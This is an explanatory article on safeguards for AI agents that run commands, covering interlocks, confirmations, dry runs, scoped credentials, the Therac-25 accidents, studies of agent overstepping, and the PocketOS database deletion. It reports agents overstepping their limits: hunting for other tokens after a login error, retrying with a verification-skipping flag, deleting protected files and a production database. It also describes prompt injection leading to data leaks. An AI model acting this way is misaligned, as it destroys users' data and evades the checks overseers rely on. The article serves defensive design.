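# Interlocks, confirmations and dry runs for AI agents that execute commands

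## What an interlock is, and what changes when an AI agent gives the commands

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools, such as a command line, over many steps. Programmers and system administrators now let agents edit source code, change databases and release software. Some of these actions can't be undone, such as deleting a database table that has no backup. To limit the damage, engineers borrow safeguards that factories and system administrators have used for decades. They restrict what the agent can reach, check its commands before they run, preview changes and ask a person to confirm irreversible actions. The oldest of these safeguards is the interlock, a mechanism that makes an action impossible until a stated condition is met, whatever the operator wants.

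### How a command reaches the computer

A language model produces only text. For that text to do anything, ordinary software has to sit around the model, pass its commands to the computer and hand back the results. This software is the harness, and it can also check a command or refuse it. Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode are products of this kind. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, describe the loop: the model proposes a shell command, a file edit or a call to an online service, the harness runs it and returns the result, and the cycle repeats until the turn ends. (A shell is the program that takes typed commands and has the operating system carry them out.)

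Suppose the owner of a small booking company asks an agent to add a column to the bookings table and release the new version of the website. The model reads the project's files, writes a migration (a script that changes the structure of a database), and proposes a command to run it. The harness passes the command to a shell, which starts a database program. That program logs in to the database server with a password from a configuration file and sends the change.

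At each of these hand-overs, something can stop the command. The harness can refuse to run it, the operating system can deny access to the password file, and the server can reject the account. An instruction to the agent such as "never touch production" can't block the command at any of these points. (Production is the live system that real users depend on, as opposed to staging, a copy for testing.) The instruction acts only on the model, whose output is what needs checking.

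### Four safeguards and their industrial originals

*Interlocks as machine safety devices* (Hutter, 2007) defines an interlock as something that prevents an inappropriate manoeuvre or brings the system to a safe state if someone makes one. On a factory machine, for example, a switch cuts power to the motor when a worker opens the guard. Many hosted databases offer a software counterpart called deletion protection. While this setting is on, the service rejects every request to delete the database, and anyone who wants to delete it must first turn the setting off in a separate step. An interlock blocks only the action its designer had in mind. Deletion protection usually covers the database as a whole, so a command that empties one table inside it still runs.

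A confirmation requires a person to approve an action before it runs. In the control room of a power grid, an operator selects a circuit breaker on the screen, sees which one the system has marked, and then gives a second command to open it. By default, Claude Code also asks the user for approval before it runs commands or modifies files, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anyone who clicks yes can let the action run, including someone too tired of prompts to read them.

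In a dry run, a tool reports what a command would change without changing it. Machinists can have a computer-controlled mill draw the cutter's path on its screen before cutting starts. Many command-line tools have a similar option. For example, `git clean -n` lists the files that `git clean` would delete.

Scoped permission limits access to the resources, operations and time that one task needs. A plant's permit-to-work, for example, covers one repair to one pump during one shift. For the booking company, the equivalent could be a database account that can alter the bookings table but cannot delete anything, and that expires after an hour.

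Interlocks also differ in whether they only control starting, like the one that lets a car start only in Park, or can stop a machine that is already running, like the one that stops a snow thrower's blade when the user lets go of the handle. Hutter quotes the American standard for mechanical power presses, which defines an interlocked guard as one that keeps the press from starting a stroke unless the guard encloses the danger zone. The same standard requires the motor's interlock to prevent "initiation or continued activation" of the stroke unless the motor is running forward.

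In software, a condition for continuing is harder to get right than a condition for starting. Stopping a press makes it safer, but stopping a script halfway may leave half the bookings in the old format and half in the new. Databases partly solve this with transactions, which are groups of changes that the server applies completely or not at all, so cancelling one restores the earlier state. Deleted files and sent emails have no such mechanism. Most of the useful checks on an agent therefore have to come before the command starts.

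Factory workers also distinguish an interlock from a lockout. In a lockout, the worker switches off the energy source, padlocks the switch and keeps the key. An interlock opens the control circuit but leaves the hazardous energy connected. The trade magazine ISHN gives the example of a washing machine. A switch under the lid keeps the drum still while the lid is open, but the machine remains plugged in, and a child who presses the switch with a pencil can make the drum turn. US workplace rules, which Hutter also quotes, therefore do not accept an interlock on electrical equipment as a substitute for lockout.

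For an agent, the equivalent of a lockout is a missing credential. If the production password is not on the machine where the agent works, and the agent has no other way to get it, no command it writes will open the production database. A check in the harness is closer to the lid switch, and agents do find ways around such checks. In one incident that Anthropic adapted from its internal log, a release command failed a preliminary check and the agent tried again with a flag that skips verification.

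### The Therac-25

The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, is an unusually well-documented example of what happens when software takes over the work of hardware interlocks. AECL, a Canadian state company, made the machine, and hospitals in the United States and Canada had eleven of them. Between June 1985 and January 1987, Therac-25 machines gave six patients massive overdoses. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs the events from lawsuits and regulators' files.

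The Therac-25 could treat shallow tissue with electrons or deeper tissue with X-rays, and a turntable moved the right equipment into the beam for each mode. If the turntable position didn't match the beam, a concentrated electron beam could hit the patient. The earlier Therac-20 had independent protective circuits and mechanical interlocks to prevent this. AECL decided not to duplicate all of them on the Therac-25 and left much of the checking to the software.

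In March 1986, at a clinic in Tyler, Texas, an operator typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron. She corrected the letter and returned to the command line within eight seconds. The machine was setting its magnets during that time, and a programming error made the software miss the edit. The turntable moved to the electron position while the beam kept its X-ray settings. The machine stopped with the message "Malfunction 54" and displayed a dose far below the prescribed one. The operator was used to harmless stops like this, so she pressed "P" for proceed, and the beam fired again. Based on later simulations, the patient received an estimated 16,500 to 25,000 rads instead of the prescribed 180, and died five months later. A second patient at the clinic received an overdose in the same way the following month and died within three weeks.

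The Therac-20 contained the same programming error as the Therac-25. At the University of Chicago, fuses and breakers on a Therac-20 tripped whenever a new class of students began to practise on it, and the physicist Frank Borger eventually traced the failures to unusual editing sequences at the console. In Leveson and Turner's comparison, the error was only a nuisance on the Therac-20 because protective circuits kept the beam from turning on, but it led to deaths on the Therac-25.

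At Yakima, Washington, in January 1987, a different error defeated an interlock that existed only in software. The program checked the turntable only when a one-byte number was not zero. It added one to this number on every pass instead of setting it to a fixed value. A byte can't hold a value above 255, so on every 256th pass the number returned to zero and the program skipped the check. The operator happened to press the "set" button during one of these passes. The patient may have received 8,000 to 10,000 rads instead of 86.

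The proceed key, a confirmation that had stopped carrying information, deserves as much attention as the missing hardware. In Hamilton, Ontario, in 1985, an operator pressed it four times while the display showed "no dose"; a technician later estimated the real dose at 13,000 to 17,000 rads. Canadian regulators then asked AECL to make such malfunctions end the treatment and to install an independent interlock on the turntable. AECL reduced the permitted retries from five to three and installed no interlock. The US Food and Drug Administration insisted on a hardware interlock for the turntable only after the second Yakima overdose. The repairs also included a circuit that shuts off the beam after a single excessive pulse, which Leveson and Turner describe as a safeguard independent of the software.

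Leveson and Turner warn against blaming the Therac-25 accidents on a single bug. AECL's 1983 safety analysis apparently left out the software, and the company was slow to follow up on complaints. One of their lessons is not to remove standard hardware interlocks when adding computer control. In *The Therac-25*, a retrospective written some thirty years after the accidents, Leveson observed that software often controls the hardware backups that remain.

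The Therac-20's circuits worked because they did not rely on the program whose mistakes they had to catch. A database can't have a mechanical guard, but the same independence matters for checks on AI agents. A check that the agent can edit, or that relies on the agent's own account of what it is doing, is not independent, even if its code is flawless.

### Forcing functions

The cognitive scientist Donald Norman took the idea from machines to interfaces. In *The Design of Everyday Things* (1988) he used the term "forcing function" for a constraint under which failure at one stage prevents the next step from happening. A microwave oven that cannot run with its door open is his kind of interlock. He also described lock-ins, which keep a user from leaving an operation too early, as when a word processor will not close until the user has decided about unsaved changes. (Norman's third type, the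 lockout, is a barrier that keeps people out of a dangerous place, and has nothing to do with the electrician's padlock.)

A forcing function does not depend on the operator's memory, attention or good intentions. Designers wanted that property because people forget things, and it is also why forcing functions still work when the operator is an AI agent. An agent can lose track of an instruction from forty steps earlier not to run a command, but a server that rejects the command will still reject it. Lock-ins also work with agents, such as a test that must pass before the agent may report a task as done.

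### Where the comparison with a plant breaks down

*What SCADA taught me about AI systems*, a short note by a practitioner with experience in both fields, applies four habits from SCADA to coding agents. SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) is the software operators use to monitor and control plants, pipelines and grids. The first habit is to check that information is current, for example by rereading a file before editing it. Second, the agent should be free to inspect widely but need approval to alter shared systems. Third, records should allow someone to reconstruct what the agent saw, decided and ran. Fourth, dangerous commands should have added friction, through dry runs, scoped permissions, explicit approval for public releases, and verification before any claim that the work is finished. This advice is based on experience and is not backed by measurements. By the note's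 own account, the analogy also fails if taken too literally, because SCADA assumes a far more explicit model of the process than a language model has.

That concession is important, though it comes near the end of the note. A press makes one kind of movement, and a pumping station has a fixed number of valves and pumps, so the designer can list the dangerous combinations and build an interlock for each. A shell accepts an unlimited number of commands, and the effect of each depends on what the computer holds at that moment. For example, `rm -rf "$DIR"/*` deletes everything in the folder named by the variable DIR. If that folder holds temporary files, the command is routine. If someone forgot to set DIR, the same command tells the shell to delete from the top of the file system. The effect of `make clean` is even harder to predict from the command alone, because it does whatever the project's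 build file lists under "clean".

A check that reads only the text of a command cannot tell whether running it would be harmless or ruinous. Anthropic's engineers ran into this problem when they tried to list the permissions that effectively let an agent run any code, and they acknowledge that "any list will inevitably be incomplete". They instead judge a command by its real effect. If an agent writes commands into a file and then runs the file, they judge the file's contents.

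A second difference is that an agent may be able to change its own safeguards. A press operator does not normally rewire the guard during a shift, but an agent's ordinary work is editing files and running commands, and its safeguards may be configured in a file it can edit. Anthropic's default rules therefore block changes to the agent's own permission settings.

The comparison with a plant holds better the closer the interlock is to what it protects. A database server has a limited set of operations and accounts, much as a plant has a limited set of valves. Designers can therefore define a precise condition for an interlock at the server, while one at the shell has to rely on a guess about what a line of text will do.

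### Why an agent takes a dangerous action

Anthropic gives four reasons. The first is overeagerness, where the agent understands the goal and tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorized. One agent hit a login error partway through a task and began searching environment variables and configuration files for other access tokens. The second is honest mistakes, where the agent misjudges how far an action reaches, for instance by mistaking a shared resource for a test copy. Third, an agent may follow injected instructions, which an attacker has planted in a web page, a file or the output of a tool. Finally, the model may pursue a goal of its own. When it published the post, Anthropic reported that it did not see this in practice, though it tests each model for it.

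Anthropic argues that the defence in all four cases is to block the action. This is a strong argument for interlocks over written rules. A rule in the agent's instructions can reduce overeagerness and may prevent some mistakes. But an injected instruction is text that competes with the rule, and a model with goals of its own has a reason to ignore the rule. Permissions at the database server work the same way whatever led to the command.

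### How far written instructions get

Two studies from 2026 measured the most ordinary case, in which nobody attacks the agent and the user asks for something reasonable.

For *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 500 scenarios containing traps. In one, a user casually asks an agent to tidy up a folder of five files. Two are rubbish, two belong to the project, and the fifth, `.env.old`, holds the only copy of the production passwords. In the paper's illustration, three of four agent products deleted it. The team tested four products with six models in 15 combinations, for about 7,500 runs, with confirmations off. They used a fixed program to check logs and file snapshots for whether the agent had triggered a trap.

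They also ran a smaller experiment on 76 scenarios in Claude Code, using two versions of each prompt that were identical except that one included a block of text stating what the user consented to. Including the block cut the share of runs in which agents overstepped from 17.1% to 0.0% with GLM-4.6, from 21.1% to 3.9% with MiniMax-M2.7, and from 15.8% to 3.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Taken alone, these results suggest that written instructions can prevent most overstepping.

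That finding does not hold up well on the full set of 500, where wording, files and distractions all varied at once. Agents still overstepped in 11.8% of runs with GLM-4.6 and 10.1% with MiniMax-M2.7 when the prompt explicitly marked things as out of scope. Without such a statement, the rates were 14.4% and 13.2%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The team also acknowledges that the small experiment is unreliable. Without the consent text, MiniMax-M2.7 overstepped in 21.1% of runs the first time, but in 6.6% when the experiment was repeated with another random seed. In one run on the full set, the agent deleted a file marked "do not delete" even though the prompt explicitly stated the scope.

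The choice of harness made a much larger difference. These are the overstepping rates on the full set for the three models that ran in all four products:

| Harness | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax-M2.7 | GLM-4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% |

Qu and colleagues credit OpenHands' low rates to its tendency to stop and ask before continuing. This is plausible, but the study did not isolate that tendency from the many other differences between the products. The absolute rates are probably somewhat too high, because when people re-examined 50 runs, they judged 6 of the 25 that the program had flagged to be defensible and found no overstepping that it had missed. A follow-up, *SNARE* (2026), reports a rate of 19.51% across four agents and five models, but its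 method searches for scenarios that provoke the behaviour, so the figure is a poor guide to how often it happens in ordinary use.

Ji and colleagues asked what happens when the instruction leaves something out. They took 69 operations tasks, such as deleting old branches of a code repository or rolling back a release, and wrote each in 32 ways, for a total of 2,208 prompts. The versions differed only in how clearly they stated the action, how precisely they named the target, and whether the action would affect a contained system or a shared one. The team tested Claude Haiku 4.5, Codex-5.1-mini and DeepSeek-v4 in OpenCode, and ran Haiku again in Claude Code and Codex-5.1-mini in Codex. Confirmations were off here too, and a program compared the system's state before and after each run.

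Agents hit a wrong target or exceeded the necessary scope in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which they acted, depending on the combination. The range is 27.0% to 46.3% of all runs, including those where the agent asked a question or stopped.

How clearly the prompt identified the target mattered most. When the prompt named it in full, 67.9% of the runs with an action were correct and went no further than necessary. When the prompt said something like "the old one" and several objects matched, the share fell to 8.6%. This pattern was behind the loss of PocketOS's production database in 2026, when an agent with a staging task acted on the live system. Precise instructions clearly help, but even with the target named in full, about a third of the runs with an action overstepped. That average includes prompts that were vague about what to do with the target.

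Warning agents that a system was shared or in production had almost no effect. They acted in 64.0% of runs when the prompt said this, and in 65.5% when it placed the operation on a contained system. The type of system had a larger effect. On tasks that change one definite object, such as an issue or a build file, agents exceeded their scope in 14.4% to 37.6% of runs, depending on the category. For deployment and traffic control the rate was 59.8%, because a change there passes through machinery that other services share.

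Both studies switched confirmations off, so the rates apply to agents running without them and do not predict accidents in a company that uses them. Neither study included the strongest models available by autumn 2026, which may do better or may just act more often.

The booking company's request has the weaknesses that Ji and colleagues measured. It names the bookings table but not the database, and the staging copy also has a bookings table. "Release the new version" involves deployment, where agents often overstepped. Fixing the wording would take the owner a minute and is worth doing, but judging by these figures, a sizeable share of the risk would remain. Reducing that risk means changing which databases the agent can log into.

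## Sorting commands by possible damage and limiting what the agent can reach

Before the owner of the booking company can decide which databases the agent should log into, someone has to find out what the agent can reach now. A coding agent on a laptop normally runs under its user's account, so it can read the same files, use the same saved passwords and contact the same servers. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) contrasts this with the principle of least privilege, which the computer scientists Saltzer and Schroeder set out in 1975. They wanted every program to have only the privileges its job requires, so that "the default situation is lack of access".

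### Listing and sorting what the agent can do

The list should start from credentials, files and network connections. Nobody can list every command a shell accepts, but the owner can write down each password and token on the machine and the most destructive thing each permits. At the booking company, the list includes the staging database password, the production password in a configuration file, a token for the hosting company, and the login for the service that emails booking confirmations. The agent could use the email login even though adding a column doesn't require it.

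For each action on the list, the owner then asks whether someone can undo it, how much it affects, whom it affects, and whether its effect extends outside the system.

An action only counts as reversible if someone can name the steps for undoing it, and preferably has tried them. Git restores a badly edited source file in seconds, but restoring a dropped table from last night's backup takes longer and loses every booking made since. The number of people affected often depends more on the target than on the command, since the same migration inconveniences one tester on staging and every customer in production.

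Effects that leave the system include payments, public posts and emails, which nobody can call back. Reading data can also have such an effect, because whatever a command prints becomes input to the model, and if another company hosts the model, that company receives the text. For example, printing the bookings table changes no data but sends customers' names to that company.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, sorted tools in a similar way. Three people labelled 120 tools from servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside services. They labelled each tool by its type of action, the sensitivity of the data, and whether it affected other people, money or the physical world. They agreed closely, so the result does not depend much on who does the sorting.

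A language model did the same job less reliably. Yan simulated rules that banned one category of action at a time. With the model's labels, the rules let through 14% of the tools in the banned category and blocked 4% of the tools outside it. The model was given only each tool's name, description and input format, and its labels for ambiguous tools sometimes changed from run to run. The model can draft the list, but a person should check it.

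Choosing a safeguard begins with whether the task needs the action at all. If it doesn't, the owner removes the access and has nothing further to decide. If it does, the three answers determine how much checking is worthwhile. This is how the actions might look for the booking company:

| Action | Can someone undo it? | Whom does it affect? | Does the effect leave the system? | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
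| Read the application logs | Nothing to undo | Nobody, unless the logs name customers | Yes, the model's host receives the text | Allow, with customer details removed |
| Edit source files | Yes, with Git | The developer | No | Allow inside the project folder |
| Delete untracked files with `git clean` | No, Git has no copy | The developer | No | Dry run first |
| Install a software package | Usually | The agent's machine | No, but outside code comes in | Allow from listed sources only |
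| Migrate the staging database | Yes, by making a new copy | Testers | No | Allow, with a staging-only account |
| Read customers' rows in production | Nothing to undo | Every customer in the table | Yes, the model's host receives them | No access; supply only the table's structure |
| Migrate the production database | A new column, yes; lost data, only from a backup | All customers and staff | No | Trial on staging, fresh backup, confirmation by the owner |
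| Release the new version | Partly, by going back to the old one | All customers | Yes, the public sees it | Explicit approval |
| Email customers about the release | No | All customers | Yes | No access; the task doesn't need it |
| Delete the production database or its backups | No | Everyone | No | No credential that permits it |

The staging and production migrations can use the same command and file, so the database server is the best place to tell them apart, provided the two databases require different logins.

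### Deriving rules from losses

A table of single actions misses harm that comes from a sequence. Reading a private file and posting on a public page may each be acceptable, but doing one after the other can publish the file. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) reports that planted instructions led an agent on GitHub, the code-hosting site, to do this with private data. To find such sequences in advance, the paper adapts System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a hazard analysis method that engineers use in aviation and for autonomous vehicles. Nancy Leveson, who also investigated the Therac-25 accidents, developed STPA to find accidents in which every component works as designed but the combination is dangerous.

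Doshi and colleagues illustrate the method with the example of an agent that resolves calendar conflicts and emails the people involved. A user's appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease clashes with a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and tells a colleague why.

The analysis starts with everyone the agent affects, including people who never use it, such as the colleague. For each of them, the analyst writes down what they value and how it could be lost. Privacy, for example, could be lost through a leak of private information. The analyst then looks for behaviour that could cause the loss, decides whether the loss is serious enough to address, and writes a requirement, here that emails must leave out private reasons unless the user authorizes them. Finally, the analyst restates the requirement as a rule that software can check, in this case that no email may contain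 data that is private to someone other than the recipient. Software outside the agent enforces the rule by intercepting each tool call before it runs.

The resulting rules can block a sequence of actions, require one, allow one without asking, or make the user confirm it. For the booking company, an obvious loss is a customer who arrives and finds no booking. A migration that deletes rows could cause it. So could a release that goes live before its migration and fails on every new booking because the column doesn't exist yet. These rules would follow:

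- **Block:** the agent may not delete rows or tables in production.
- **Require:** before a production migration, the same file must have run successfully on staging and a backup must have finished within the past hour. The migration must come before the release.
- **Allow:** the agent may migrate staging as often as it likes.
- **Confirm:** the owner approves the production migration and the release.

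The rules about order justify the extra work, because sorting the actions one at a time would not have produced them.

The evidence for the method is still limited. Doshi and colleagues built a formal model of the calendar agent and used a program to search every sequence of steps up to a fixed length. The program quickly found leaks without the rules but none with them, and the rules still allowed harmless sequences. They did not test the rules on a running agent. They also cover only agents with one narrow task, because precise requirements are hard to write for a general-purpose agent. A coding agent with a shell is about as general as agents get, so the method suits the database and the release process better than the shell.

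### Narrowing access step by step

**Leave tools out.** An agent can't call a tool that it doesn't have. Brooker, in *Agent Safety is a Box*, separates the choice of which tools an agent gets from the limits on what it may do with them. In his design for cloud agents, every tool call passes through a gateway outside the agent, and the network blocks all other traffic. The gateway might, for instance, permit refunds only below $500, and that limit holds whatever instructions an attacker manages to plant. (Brooker works for Amazon Web Services, which sells such a gateway.)

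Leaving out a powerful tool also works better than trusting the agent to choose a narrower one. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a 544-scenario test in which 6 of 11 agents picked a more powerful tool than necessary in over 30% of cases.

Shortening the list of tools does little on its own to limit an agent that has a shell. Even without a "delete database" tool, the agent can send the same request over the internet from the command line if it has a credential and a connection. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) therefore applies least privilege not only to the list of tools but also to individual calls and their arguments, the data returned, and any helper agents. At the booking company, a database tool might connect only to staging and return the structure of the table without customers' names. A helper agent that runs the tests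 would get no database access.

Many existing permission systems don't limit an agent to the specific operation its task requires. OAuth, the standard behind many "log in with" buttons, typically grants permission for a type of operation. Sharma, Jiang and colleagues point out in *PAuth* that an agent asked to send $100 to Bob receives permission to make transfers in general.

**An agent should start with read-only access.** Reading a table's structure and changing it should require different accounts. Ordinary grants in MySQL and PostgreSQL can't produce an account that can add columns but not delete them. In MySQL, an administrator can grant permission to alter a table without permission to drop it, but permission to alter includes deleting columns. In PostgreSQL, only the table's owner or an administrator can alter it, and both can also drop it. It is safer to let the agent write the migration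 file and have a separate release job run it after a person has approved it. Only the release job should have the password for the account that can change tables.

The staging and production databases need different passwords, and the agent's machine should hold only the one for staging. Someone should then try the staging login on the production server to make sure the server rejects it.

*Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) recommends that a separate service issue a new short-lived credential for each operation, so that a credential leaked into a log soon becomes useless. Expiry does little against an agent that misuses a credential immediately, but it prevents old credentials from remaining valid in files for months after everyone has forgotten what they can do.

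Employees rarely have access limited to a single task. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) explains that companies settled for role-based permissions because no one could reconfigure an employee's access for every task. An agent's task arrives as text, so software can work out the permissions each time and withhold every credential the task doesn't need.

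**File and network limits.** *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) provides a complete Linux configuration, built to measure the drawbacks of such limits. The agent runs as an ordinary user who can't become an administrator. It can write to the project folder, temporary folders and a few caches, but system directories are read-only. All network traffic goes through a proxy, a program that forwards requests, and the agent can't change the proxy's settings. The proxy allows connections to 205 domains that developers commonly need, plus the agent vendor's servers. It blocks the internal address where a cloud machine can get its own credentials. Before each run, a script tries to break every restriction, and the run doesn't start if any attempt succeeds.

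This configuration protects files from changes but leaves them readable, so the booking company would also have to block the agent from reading other projects and any folder that holds passwords. The list of domains also has a gap, because an agent that can reach a code-hosting site to download a library can often upload files there too.

**No credential that can change the production database should be able to delete its backups.** The owner can keep them in a separate account, or in storage with a retention lock that rejects deletions for a set number of days. The hosting company Railway offers PostgreSQL users a continuous archive in a separate storage bucket, from which they can restore the database to any moment in the archived period. This is much safer than a copy on the same disk, but a token with full access to the account might still reach the bucket, so the owner should check which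 tokens can delete it.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. An AI agent deleted the company's production database at Railway on 24 April 2026, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*.

*An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* is an account by Crane, the founder of PocketOS. The agent was Cursor, a coding product, running Claude Opus 4.6 on a routine task in staging. It ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, a virtual disk on which Railway stores data. It searched for a token that would let it do this and found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but the agent used it to delete the volume with a single request to Railway's API, the interface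 that programs use. The deletion took nine seconds and destroyed the production database along with the backups stored on the same volume. The newest backup that Crane could restore was three months old.

The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars, but the rental companies had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

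When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. This is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because a model composes such an explanation afterwards. Crane's more useful evidence is that both Cursor's instructions and his company's project rules warned against destructive actions. He concludes that limits belong in the API and its tokens.

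*Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by Abdelwahab, gives Railway's account. The request carried a valid token, and the API ran it as it would for any script. Anyone who deleted the volume in Railway's dashboard would have had 48 hours to undo the deletion, but the API deleted it immediately.

The two accounts conflict over tokens. Crane writes that every Railway token is effectively all-powerful. Abdelwahab replies that Railway already offered tokens for a single workspace, project or environment, and that the token in this incident covered the entire account. He concedes that the token creation process didn't make the choice obvious and that "the path of least resistance" led to too much access. But the narrower tokens he describes limit where a token works, and he doesn't say that any of them limits which operations it permits. Even with the narrowest scope, a token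 for managing domains in production might therefore have been able to delete the production volume. Crane also demands tokens limited by operation, which is the stronger part of his case.

They also differ over backups. Crane quotes Railway's documentation, which warned that wiping a volume deletes its backups. Abdelwahab says Railway also keeps offsite copies in case of disaster, whether or not the customer has set up backups. Railway did recover the database, as Tom's Hardware also reported, and Abdelwahab says the customer got all its data back. Crane had no way to start the recovery himself, and more than 30 hours after the deletion Railway still couldn't tell him whether recovery was possible.

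Afterwards, Railway extended the dashboard's 48-hour delay on deletions to those made through the API, and it now delays the deletion of backups too. Abdelwahab also promised to reexamine how users choose a token's scope.

Each step had a limit that could have stopped it:

| What happened | Limit that would have stopped it |
|---|---|
| The agent searched unrelated files and found a token | File limits that hide everything outside the task, or no stored token at all |
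| The token still worked | A short expiry time |
| A staging task reached production | A token valid only for staging |
| A token for web domains deleted a volume | Permission for domain operations only |
| The request reached Railway | A network block on Railway's API, if the task didn't need it |
| The volume disappeared at once | A deletion delay at the service |
| The backups disappeared with it | Backups that the token couldn't delete |

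Any one of the first five would have kept the database intact, but they are easy to name in hindsight. Crane writes that the company would never have stored the token if it had known what the token could do. That is the reason to record the most destructive use of every credential when making the list, and to test the credential on a scratch project if the documentation is unclear.

Railway's new delay doesn't protect data inside a volume that still exists. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup* (docrocket-mad), a customer on Railway's forum describes running a command that deletes a whole group of tables. The first reply was that Railway could do nothing unless the customer had made or enabled backups. The customer pointed to the offsite copies from the PocketOS case and asked for an engineer.

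### Who should write the rules

At a small company, the person who sets an agent's limits may never have administered a server. In August 2026, Yan tested how 113 people without a software background handle that job. They supervised a simulated assistant through a scripted day of emails, a trip to the airport and follow-up work. Of the 18 actions the assistant proposed, 11 were necessary for the day's tasks and 7 were overeager, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading bank transactions to help with a travel budget.

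One group approved or denied every action. In another group, a model let eight actions run and passed the other ten to the participant, including all seven overeager ones. The third group set rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and accessing private information.

| | Approved every action | Model screened actions first | Wrote rules in advance |
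|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overeager actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent on decisions and rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

People who wrote their own rules were the worst protected. They trailed the group that approved every action by 20.1 percentage points after statistical adjustment. They also trailed the group with the model by 14.5 points, but that difference was no longer reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

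Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they had to make most decisions themselves during the day. They then approved 133 of the 199 overeager actions that came up. "Never" blocked all 31 overeager actions it covered, but also 11 necessary ones. Only 10 of the 35 participants chose "never" for private information, where it would have blocked no necessary actions because both actions in that category were overeager.

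Yan's study doesn't show why people with rules approved more when asked. No one's real money or messages were at stake, and late recruits all went into the group that wrote rules, although the result was similar without them. The finding is still a good reason to distrust "ask" as a default. In the booking company's table, a person decides only about the production migration and the release. The owner can settle the other rows beforehand, without a prompt on the screen or a half-finished job waiting.

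*Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?* tested whether an agent could work out its own limits on 120 realistic terminal tasks. A model read each task, inspected the environment and wrote a policy listing which files the agent could read, change or execute. The researchers compared these policies with permissions that people had reviewed, then ran the tasks under them to see if the tasks still worked and if attacks succeeded.

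Leading models often wrote policies that left out access the task required and also granted access that was sensitive or unnecessary. More reasoning didn't fix this, and only made each model more consistently too broad or too strict. Models did better when they worked in two steps, first simulating the task to list all the access it might need, then questioning each entry. This raised success on sensitive tasks by up to 15.8% for models that tended to be too strict, and attacks succeeded less often on every model tested.

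The booking company can borrow the two passes and add a practical check from *Aletheia* (2026), which looks for unnecessary permissions in the rules a software project gives its coding agents. It removes one permission and runs the task again. If the task still passes its tests, the permission was probably unnecessary. The tests must come from the task, not from the rules under suspicion. Otherwise a malicious rule could make uploading a file a condition of success, and the upload would look necessary.

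*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* warns that when permissions are derived from the wording of a task, a manipulated prompt can request more access than the user intended. A fixed upper limit on access, such as keeping production passwords off the machine, should therefore apply whatever the model proposes.

### What narrow permissions cost

Setting an agent's permissions takes judgement as well as time. Some tasks have more than one smallest set of permissions, each allowing different operations, so software cannot simply look up the right one. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) checked the permission tables that Google and Microsoft publish and found this for about 30% of the tasks on Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft's office services, and 3.2% of Google's. Someone has to choose between these sets, and Microsoft's own scale of permission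 levels is a poor guide because it gives the same level to one permission that opens 11 endpoints (the addresses a program can call) and another that opens 355.

Davidovich and colleagues measured what happens once the limits are in place. They ran 12 models, most of them in their vendors' own harnesses, on 89 command-line tasks with no limits, then with an ordinary user account instead of an administrator's, and finally with their full configuration. Each agent attempted each task three times per setting. Seven tasks were impossible under the full configuration. These are the results for the other 82:

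| Outcome (share of runs) | No limits | Ordinary user account | All limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 72.5% | 66.9% | 65.1% |
| Ran out of time | 12.0% | 14.5% | 16.4% |
| Wrong solution | 12.8% | 15.5% | 15.5% |
| Stopped early | 2.4% | 2.6% | 2.7% |

Taking away administrator rights caused most of the loss. Adding the file and network limits and tightening the privilege rules added less than two points to the loss, which is little for the protection they offer.

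The averages combine agents that the limits affected very differently. Over all 89 tasks, Claude Sonnet 5's success rate fell by 18.3 points and its spending rose by 21.4%. Grok 4.5 lost only 7.1 points but spent 167.3% more. Three attempts per task are too few to rank the agents, and the study measured only how the limits affected success rates and spending, not how much damage they prevent. Davidovich and colleagues work for Accomplish AI, which also paid for the experiments.

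Agents rarely gave up when they met a limit. Davidovich and colleagues read 200 restricted runs of one agent on two tasks. The typical cost roughly tripled on both tasks, though the success rate held steady on one of them. They traced almost all the extra spending to workarounds, such as building software from source because the download was blocked. Nobody had told the agents about the limits, and they saw only ordinary error messages. Stating the limits in the prompt might save some of this effort, though the study didn't test that.

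These workarounds were harmless, but the PocketOS agent was also working around an access problem when it searched for a token. If an agent tends to try another route after a refusal, limits on the database protect much less when a powerful token is stored in a nearby file.

A stalled task also puts pressure on the owner to give the agent more access. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* describes the dilemma with a coding assistant connected to GitHub: a useful agent needs authority that can change, because its next task may require more than the last. If the booking company's agent gets stuck on the evening of the release, the owner's quickest fix is to paste in the production password, which then stays on the machine.

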